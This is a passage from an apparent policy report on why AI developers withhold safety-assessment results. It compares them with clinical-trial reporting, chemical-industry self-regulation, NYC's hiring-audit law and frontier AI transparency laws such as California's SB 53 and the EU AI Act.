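Companies like to publish what their models can do because it helps sell them, but Wan and colleagues argue that publishing risk results could increase a company's liability and encourage lawsuits from people or businesses that the model harms. Consistent with this, developers often name their safeguards without saying how well they work. They are much more open about their terms of use, which set out who is liable for what and can help a developer defend itself in court.

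This is only circumstantial evidence that legal fears keep results private, since staff also skip the sections on harm in internal templates that no outsider will read. The evidence from other products is more direct. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked unpublished company research which found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Two years later, dozens of American states sued the company, by then called Meta, and cited its internal research to argue that it had misled the public about the risks to young people.

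Withholding an assessment only partly protects a company, because an American court can order it to hand over relevant documents once somebody sues. A company that worries mainly about lawsuits therefore has a reason to avoid doing the research, or to destroy it afterwards. In 2006, the federal judge in the US government's case against Philip Morris and other tobacco companies found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. Legal protection for candid reports might weaken this incentive.

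Publishing can also reduce legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies could lower their liability by using independent verification to show that they follow the industry's best practices. That is plausible for a company with good results, but a company whose report shows it knew about a danger and released the model anyway would have much less to gain.

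Promising to publish every safety assessment creates a different legal risk, which an AI company can avoid by never making the promise. American consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their control over their personal data. An AI company that broke its promise even once could face a similar accusation.

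Anthropic seems to have been careful about which promises it made legally enforceable. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate document to comply just before the law took effect. The document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in the company's voluntary policy. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise the company's obligations. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the same approach, so a company that takes its voluntary promises seriously might also follow it.

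### Attackers and rivals

Some information is dangerous to publish. When a company announces a software flaw, the update protects only the users who install it, while attackers can study the announcement to learn how to exploit everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that AI takes away the time defenders used to have, leaving them a head start only while they have a newer model than the attackers do.

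Wang and colleagues accept that security may be a reason for a company not to disclose how it protects its models from theft or detects disloyal employees. They add that a company may lack the authority to publish information it has shared with a government or another company. They find silence harder to justify on other subjects, such as research into how AI could help with society's greatest challenges.

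Security is usually a better reason for removing details than for withholding a whole assessment. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It published a summary of the model's test results but reported the details of unpatched flaws confidentially.

A public warning about a dangerous capability can also reveal to competitors that a company has made a technical advance. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has proof of such a capability and must decide whether to warn the public. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its research. This hurts the laboratory most if it has a valuable lead.

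This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the model. Suppose that half of the laboratories that find a hazard have such a lead, and that the rival will speed up if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that a warning came from a leading laboratory. A laboratory gains 2 from warning people and loses between 0 and 10 from preparing the warning, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, a leading laboratory loses another 2 and any other laboratory loses another 1.

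In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. A leading laboratory loses 2 when that happens, so it expects to lose 1 by issuing a warning and does so only if preparing it costs less than 1. That is the case 10% of the time. The other laboratories expect to lose 0.5 and issue a warning 15% of the time. Leading laboratories therefore issue 40% of warnings (10 ÷ 25), and at that share the rival is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

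If a government subsidy raises the value of a warning from 2 to 3, the laboratories issue 50% more warnings, but the rival now speeds up after 75% of them. Leading laboratories still account for 40% of the warnings, so someone who studied only the published documents would not notice that the race had sped up.

Grossman argues that the sellers with the worst products are the ones tempted to stay silent. In Ding's model, that temptation falls on the most advanced laboratories, which may be no less careful than the others. An outsider who treats every silence as a sign of poor safety could therefore be wrong. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel can make the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

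There is little evidence yet of how large this effect is. Ding points out that public records can't show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI did report that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that a frontier developer can react quickly to a competitor's progress, but the rumours were about mathematics, not a safety warning.

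### Criticism for being candid

Candour about risk can also bring bad publicity. OpenAI's chief executive described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. Anthropic had already faced criticism in February 2026, when it openly dropped its implied promise to pause. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, accused the company of abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. The blogger Zvi devoted a post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to the company's retreat from its earlier commitments, including how far it had broken its promises.

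Detailed documents give critics more to attack, as xAI's published limit on dishonesty did. A communications team could easily conclude that a vague document is safer.

But these episodes don't show that candid companies suffer more overall. Journalists and watchdogs also criticised Google and xAI for launching models without cards. Anthropic was open about its decision, but it had also gone back on a promise, so some of the criticism would have been fair however it made the announcement. A proper test would compare coverage of companies that published similar bad results with coverage of companies that kept them private until someone found out.

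### Pressure to find no danger

The downsides of disclosure can also affect what an assessment concludes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

The pressure came from Anthropic's old policy. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, for biological weapons or automated AI research, the policy would have required it to protect the model against theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to reach that level of security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's models so heavily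 that the effect would be similar. An honest finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company.

Ambiguous evidence made it easier for this pressure to influence a decision. More than nine months after activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic still could not show whether the risk they addressed was high or low. When the evidence supports either answer, a company can choose the less burdensome one without anyone lying.

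Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but "felt the pressure". This is first-hand testimony about something few companies would want to admit. But it was part of an argument for a change that Karnofsky had promoted for about a year, and an employee is not the best judge of whether their employer resisted the pressure. GovAI describes the same incentive and warns that it could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk.

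Karnofsky's solution was to remove the automatic penalty. Anthropic's risk reports describe the current level of risk and no longer have to show that the company has met a particular standard. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier, but an alarming finding now has fewer consequences. One critic, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the promise to pause had been the main safety reason for having such a policy.

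In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which is consistent with Karnofsky's prediction. But it did so in a filing for its share sale, where leaving out important information can bring legal penalties, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the disclosure.

### What companies gain by publishing

Smith notes that managers in other industries disclose bad news more often than the standard models predict. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that investors will sue them if the news comes out late. AI companies have some similar reasons to publish, including customers' trust. That may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses disclosed more in the 2025 Transparency Index.

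Safety commitments can also attract staff. Several people who commented on Karnofsky's post had understood Anthropic's old policy as a firm promise, and one wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Another recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in these complaints but was surprised by how few specific examples people gave. If the commenters are right, the policy helped Anthropic recruit, and the company lost some goodwill by changing it.

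Influence over regulation may be the largest gain. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising AI regulation consists of requiring companies to have a safety policy, and that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Gallagher describes how SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all built on the companies' frameworks. A company whose documents become the model for a law has little extra work to do, while its competitors may have to catch up.

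Publishing can improve a company's own decisions too. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it wrote a report explaining why it believed they were good enough. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says that gathering the information in one place showed the company its biggest weaknesses. Staff who later proposed changes to the safeguards often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update.

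Companies get most of these gains by making a promise or publishing a reassuring result, while the legal and reputational harm falls mainly on those that publish alarming results. A company can therefore have good reasons to publish a safety framework and a list of its safeguards but withhold the results of a test in which those safeguards failed.

Wang and colleagues think companies could probably disclose somewhat more without harming their finances, reputation or security. One easy step would be to confirm that an assessment exists and give the reason for withholding it. In Dye's model, though, a company with poor results would avoid even that, because it benefits from being mistaken for a company that never did an assessment.

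## What got reports published in other fields?

Like AI companies, organisations in other fields have had reasons to keep bad results private. Drug companies and universities have often left clinical trials unpublished, and chemical companies once promised to cut pollution while judging their own progress. Decades of data from both fields show what made organisations report and what had little effect.

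### Why unfavourable trials went unpublished

Doctors need to see all the clinical trials of a drug, because even a useless drug will do well in some of them by chance.

In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (2018), Zou, Becker and colleagues examined trials behind American approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Of the 101 trials from before a 2007 reporting law applied, 72 had positive results, and journals published all of them. Journals never published 10 of the other 29, and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. If the misleading articles made the drugs look effective, a doctor who read about all 91 published trials would have thought 79 of them (87%) were positive, when 71% of all 101 trials actually were.

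Companies have a financial motive to hide bad trial results, but results also go unpublished for more mundane reasons. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then commissioner of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* mentions a lack of resources for writing articles, limited space in journals, and editors' reluctance to publish trials that ended early or went badly. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Lawyers who advise companies may be inclined to judge them kindly, but engineers give similar reasons for unfinished model cards.

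### Journals made registration a condition of publication

Registering a clinical trial means entering its design in a public database, ideally before the trial starts. If the results are never published, outsiders can then see that they are missing. The US government launched the largest such database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many sponsors (the organisations responsible for trials) did not use it.

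In 2004 a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that they would publish only registered trials, starting in 2005. Between May and October 2005, the number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714. The editors could not fine anyone, but researchers and drug companies wanted to publish in their journals, and editors lost very little by rejecting an unregistered trial.

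Companies left the main outcome field blank for about a quarter of the studies they registered in those months. The main outcome is the result by which the sponsor would judge the treatment, so sponsors who didn't specify it could still choose the most flattering result afterwards.

The rule also depends on editors applying it. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* cites Azar and colleagues, who checked 953 trials published in 2016 and 2017, more than a decade later, in four fields that US registration law does not generally cover. The share of unregistered trials ranged from 43% in nutrition to 55% in rehabilitation.

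### The US duty to report results

Registration shows that a trial exists, but not its results. A 2007 US law therefore required sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day.

For ten years, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed regulation settled most of the disagreements in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, then checked every trial whose results were due. They downloaded the whole registry at least 15 times a month from March 2018 to September 2019 and applied the regulation's criteria, leaving out trials with official permission to report late.

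Of the 4,209 trials due, sponsors had reported results for 1,722 on time and 964 late. They had reported none for the other 1,523. The table compares these findings with an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues, which DeVito and colleagues cite, and with the FDA's analysis.

| Count | Reported on time | Reported at all |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2015 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| DeVito and colleagues, September 2019 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
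| FDA, announced April 2026 | Not given | 70.4% |

Reporting has probably improved, but the table may exaggerate the improvement. Anderson and colleagues had to include some trials that the law did not cover. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA did not disclose what period it had examined. DeVito and colleagues also found that the on-time share had stopped rising by July 2018.

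Reporting remains slow even for drugs that reach the market. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year on average to appear. Not all of these delays were breaches, because a company seeking approval can get extra time.

Companies reported on time more often than universities and hospitals. The University of Oxford (2020) gives on-time shares of 50% for industry, 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government. Experience made an even bigger difference. Sponsors with the most registered trials reported 66% of them on time, compared with 21% for those with the fewest. This supports the lawyers' explanation, since a university hospital usually has less to gain than a drug company from hiding a failed drug, but is less likely to have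 staff who handle the paperwork.

However, overdue industry trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Some companies may have been hiding results they disliked, while others may have gone out of business, leaving nobody to report the results.

### Fines that nobody paid

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, or about $1.6 million for each trial in breach, but they could not find any fines. When they asked the FDA about this, an official replied that the agency's goal was "to achieve voluntary compliance with the law".

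The FDA still prefers letters to fines. By April 2026 it had issued 232 preliminary notices since 2013, according to Wicks and Clissold, and eight formal notices since 2021. That is fewer than 20 preliminary notices a year, although in March 2026 alone the FDA sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. As of July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices and penalties showed no fines against the eight recipients of formal notices. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

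The FDA has never fined anyone, so this record can't show whether fines work. Letters may well work on the sponsors who get them. Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) call them "very effective" in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, but they give no figures, and most of them worked at the FDA. A sponsor with an overdue trial also knows that it will probably never get a letter.

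Campaigners asked the FDA to use its powers more. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency refused a petition to impose fines, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices. European regulators were slow to act too. DeVito and colleagues put compliance with a similar EU rule at 49.5% in 2018. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* reported in 2026 that the European Medicines Agency had begun enforcing its requirements.

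### What did get trial results reported

The legal duty seems to have had some effect even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that reporting increased sharply as the one-year deadline approached. By contrast, *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined trials that were almost all outside the American law, and about 90% of them had no results on the registry in October 2020. The comparison is rough, because the British universities may have published results elsewhere.

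Reporting was best where sponsors wanted the FDA to approve a product and so had a strong reason to avoid displeasing it. Zou and colleagues found results on the registry for all 41 trials behind new approvals after the 2007 law applied, up from 10% before. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* reports a rise from 15% to 84% for trials of high-risk heart devices. Both studies only compare trials before and after the law, so growing pressure for openness in medicine may explain part of the rise.

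There is less evidence that the law ended the bias against bad results. Zou and colleagues found that all six later trials without positive results were published. But even if each had kept the earlier 34% chance of going unpublished, there would have been about an 8% chance that all six were published.

Universities got better at reporting clinical trial results after journalists exposed their poor records. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes how STAT News published the records of 40 named institutions and later found large gains at the same ones. Keyes and colleagues also surveyed 162 American academic organisations in 2023 and compared the answers with a survey from 2016–17. The share with a policy on reporting results had risen from 35% to 68%, and median staffing for registration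 and reporting had risen from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time job.

Extra staff appear to help directly. The Medical University of South Carolina reported a 98% increase in compliance a year after changes that included hiring a full-time administrator. But around the same time, the clearer regulation was introduced, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of this research, sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches. Publicity and the threat of losing funding may have persuaded universities to hire the staff who did the reporting.

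Published results could still be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared reports of large trials in prominent journals with the trials' registry entries and found that the two differed on at least one point in 74% of cases. Without the registry, readers would have had only the journal's version.

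### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

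Members agreed to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered practices such as running a programme to reduce waste, but did not set how much waste companies had to eliminate. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outside check was required. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

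King and Lenox examined whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members.

They first adjusted for toxicity, by dividing the weight of each chemical released by the smallest accidental spill that companies must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts the same as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products:

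relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size and type

A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next. King and Lenox also allowed for differences in companies' size, starting level of pollution and public profile. (They measured public profile by asking business students which names they recognised.)

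Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference disappeared in a stricter analysis that compared each company only with itself over time. This analysis was a weak test because it could detect an effect only in the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

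The programme also attracted companies that polluted more than others making the same products. Membership could protect a company's reputation without requiring much change, and outsiders could no longer easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Members may only have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more honestly.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry runs to improve safety. The Institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which inspected each time and once ordered a shutdown. Members therefore had a reason to take the Institute's criticism seriously.

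### What outside checks added

The chemical industry later toughened the programme. In October 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, for its article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. The trade journalist Basta later praised its "mandatory compliance and auditing features".

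It is much less clear whether these checks reduced pollution. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits King's own research with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise", and argues that successful programmes tend to combine impartial checks with some power to discipline members. But King is not a neutral judge of that research, and the account doesn't compare emissions before and after the audits. A third party can also certify that a company has a management system without finding out whether its plants pollute less.

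### The Toxics Release Inventory

King and Lenox could test the industry's claims only because the government had separately required companies to publish their emissions. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report each year to the Toxics Release Inventory if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or use more than 10,000 pounds of it in other ways.

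| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Members of the trade association | Every plant above the thresholds |
| What they report | Progress on management practices | Pounds of each chemical released |
| Who receives it | The association | The government and the public |
| Who does the measuring | The company | The company |

The Inventory also relies on self-assessment and does not itself limit how much a plant may release. Its advantage is that every company has to answer the same questions in the same units every year. King and Lenox estimate that it covered more than 95% of the chemical industry's output.

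Chemical companies' emissions, adjusted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. That is a far larger drop than anyone can credit to Responsible Care, but the Inventory may not have caused it. Every large plant had to report, so there are no similar exempt plants to compare them with, and there is no equivalent data from before 1987. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the improvement came mainly from public pressure and greater efficiency. Publishing the figures probably added to the public pressure, though new technology would have made some plants cleaner anyway.

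### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug trial ends on a particular date, but an AI model keeps changing after its release. Staged releases like Gemini 4 Carbon's also make it hard to agree when a report is late. The Inventory avoids this problem by requiring a report every year on that year's events. Anthropic's risk reports work in a similar way, and the August 2026 report corrected a mistake in the previous one.

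The lack of agreed safety tests is harder to overcome. A pound of arsenic is the same at every plant, whereas AI companies choose their own tests and ways of scoring them. Even if every developer had to publish its results, readers might still be unable to tell which model was safer. Companies could at least register their planned tests, so that readers would notice if one were missing from the final report. They would need to be able to amend the plan, because testers sometimes discover an unexpected ability only after they start. Outside checks also matter more without a common measure, because readers can't spot an implausible result by comparing it with other companies' results.

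Other lessons apply however safety is measured. A public list of the reports that are due would let outsiders count the missing ones, which they currently can't do for most AI impact assessments. The list would need a precise definition of which models count. Sponsors and regulators spent ten years arguing over which trials the 2007 law covered, and OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" raises the same kind of dispute. Giving someone the time and responsibility to finish the report should help in AI companies, as it did in universities.

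The journal editors' success is harder to repeat with AI, because a company can release a model without anyone else's permission. To repeat it, somebody would have to control access to something the company wants, such as government contracts (a later section considers the options).

Enforcement could be easier for frontier AI than for clinical trials. The FDA oversees thousands of trial sponsors, many of which run only a few trials. There are perhaps a dozen or two frontier developers, so a regulator could follow up every missing report. The hundreds of thousands of people and organisations that share models on Hugging Face are more like the smallest trial sponsors, which reported only 21% of their results on time even though the law required it.

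## What has changed where publication is required by law?

New York City was the first place in the world to make companies audit commercial algorithms for bias and publish the results. Its hiring law took effect in July 2023, two and a half years before California's law on frontier developers, so researchers and auditors have had longer to study how companies respond to it.

### New York City's hiring law

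Local Law 144 covers software that scores, ranks or filters people applying for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor once a year to check it for race and gender bias. The employer must post the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

Auditors compare how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

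If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it requires an employer to publish a low ratio but doesn't prohibit them from using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits and notices as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit.

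Some of the documents were hard to find because employers put them in page footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, often among other legal notices. When the researchers emailed the employers, two sent audits that the students had missed.

### Why nobody can calculate the compliance rate

The other 95% of employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software slightly differently, so that only one of them needs an audit. The US government's test of whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision gives federal agencies a similar way to avoid its requirements.

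When an audit is missing, outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law or the law didn't apply to it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Compliance was perfect if only 14 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but about 10% if half of them did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City.

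Some employers also appear to have finished audits and withheld them. Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

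Withholding a bad audit can make financial sense. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit could serve as evidence. Employers can also withhold bad results without revealing that they have them, as Dye's model predicts, because applicants can't distinguish these employers from those that have no tool to audit.

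The city's enforcement agency did little to remove that cover. In a December 2025 audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", as reported in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The 17 instances are unproven, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few difficult cases.

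According to the comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This is a serious weakness in a publication law, because employers that publish nothing are the hardest to catch. The agency relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who has never seen a notice has no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

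### What California requires of frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, leaves less room for argument about who is covered. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can't avoid either threshold by describing its product differently, although outsiders may not know how much computing power the company used.

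Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

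The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, but *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, notes that a developer can specify another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could therefore obey the law without publishing anything about bias, the subject model cards most often neglect.

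Developers may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify each kind of cut and keep the full version for five years, which the Seoul commitments did not require. The public can't read the missing parts, but the state can later find out what they contained.

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities need not lead to a penalty.

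The law's largest gap is that it sets few standards for what companies must promise in their frameworks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill's approach "very light-touch". A July 2025 draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies were following their own rules, but legislators removed this requirement. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check.

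### New York State, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require similar documents from frontier developers. Their dates and penalties differ a good deal.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | Due 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the public sees | Safety framework and model reports | Similar documents | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
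| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model. All three state laws require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", according to LawAI, a legal research institute, but each has its own definition of the term.

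Companies must comply with the EU's AI Act, but signing its code of practice is voluntary. A company can show compliance by signing and following the code, or it can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show compliance in some other way. Companies that follow the code are expected to send full risk assessments to the Commission's AI Office rather than publish them. The code therefore gives a regulator far more to read than SB 53 does, but it may add little to what the public can see.

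The EU's penalties are also much larger than California's. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. For a company of that size, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### Whether the laws produced more documents

The laws do not seem to have led many more companies to publish a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one in early 2026, the same number METR found before California's SB 53 took effect. Most companies large enough for SB 53 to cover already had a framework. The law could still stop them from withdrawing it, but a count of frameworks can't show whether it does.

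Companies may now be publishing model reports more promptly, since the launch record described earlier has no late cards from 2026. However, that record isn't a random sample, and OpenAI published o3's card within a day of launch, when no Californian law yet required it. Criticism of the late cards could also have made companies more careful.

SB 53 removes one excuse for late publication by requiring a report by the day a model is deployed. In 2025 Google and xAI could point out that no promise set a deadline for their model cards. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview for ordinary users would therefore count as deployment, and a limited release to selected customers might too.

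SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase, so companies can still use another excuse, that a much better-performing mode is the same model. The law was already in force when Google relied on an older model's tests for its updated Deep Think mode.

The clearest change is in the subjects companies cover. The EU code's four main categories of severe risk are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the code, uses these categories, and so does the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in 2026. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework had no separate category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project. New categories don't guarantee useful results, though, and OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as "exploratory".

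### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, complies with it through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its more specific commitments in its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

This separation mattered within two months of the law taking effect. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Had that promise been in the legally binding document, Anthropic would have had to keep it or publish the change with a justification. Because the promise was in the voluntary policy, Anthropic could drop it without changing its legal framework. (Anthropic did explain the decision at length anyway.)

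Even the stricter arrangement would have done little to protect the public, because SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it explains why. An outside audit might not help much either. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the document's requirements are designed to be easy to meet.

SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policy too, because it bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have a safeguard described in its voluntary policy, the attorney general could presumably act. But a company that openly abandons a safeguard doesn't violate this ban, because it hasn't misled anyone.

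OpenAI made a similar separation in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legal framework under SB 53 and kept the Preparedness Framework as its main safety policy. The new framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can often address better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand.

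The tiers describe what a model can do, but OpenAI does not attach specific safeguards to them. It promises measures "appropriate" to the model's capabilities and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI considers acceptable. By contrast, the METR-hosted template based on the EU code lists the safeguards required at each tier and includes estimates of when the company may reach the higher tiers.

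OpenAI may have made firmer commitments to regulators. It describes the published document as a summary of the framework it uses to follow the EU code, so the full version could contain details the public can't see.

Two companies are too few to show that the laws cause developers to promise less, and both still have more detailed voluntary policies. But both responded in much the same way, and other developers have the same legal reason to keep specific promises out of a binding document.

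### The allegations against OpenAI

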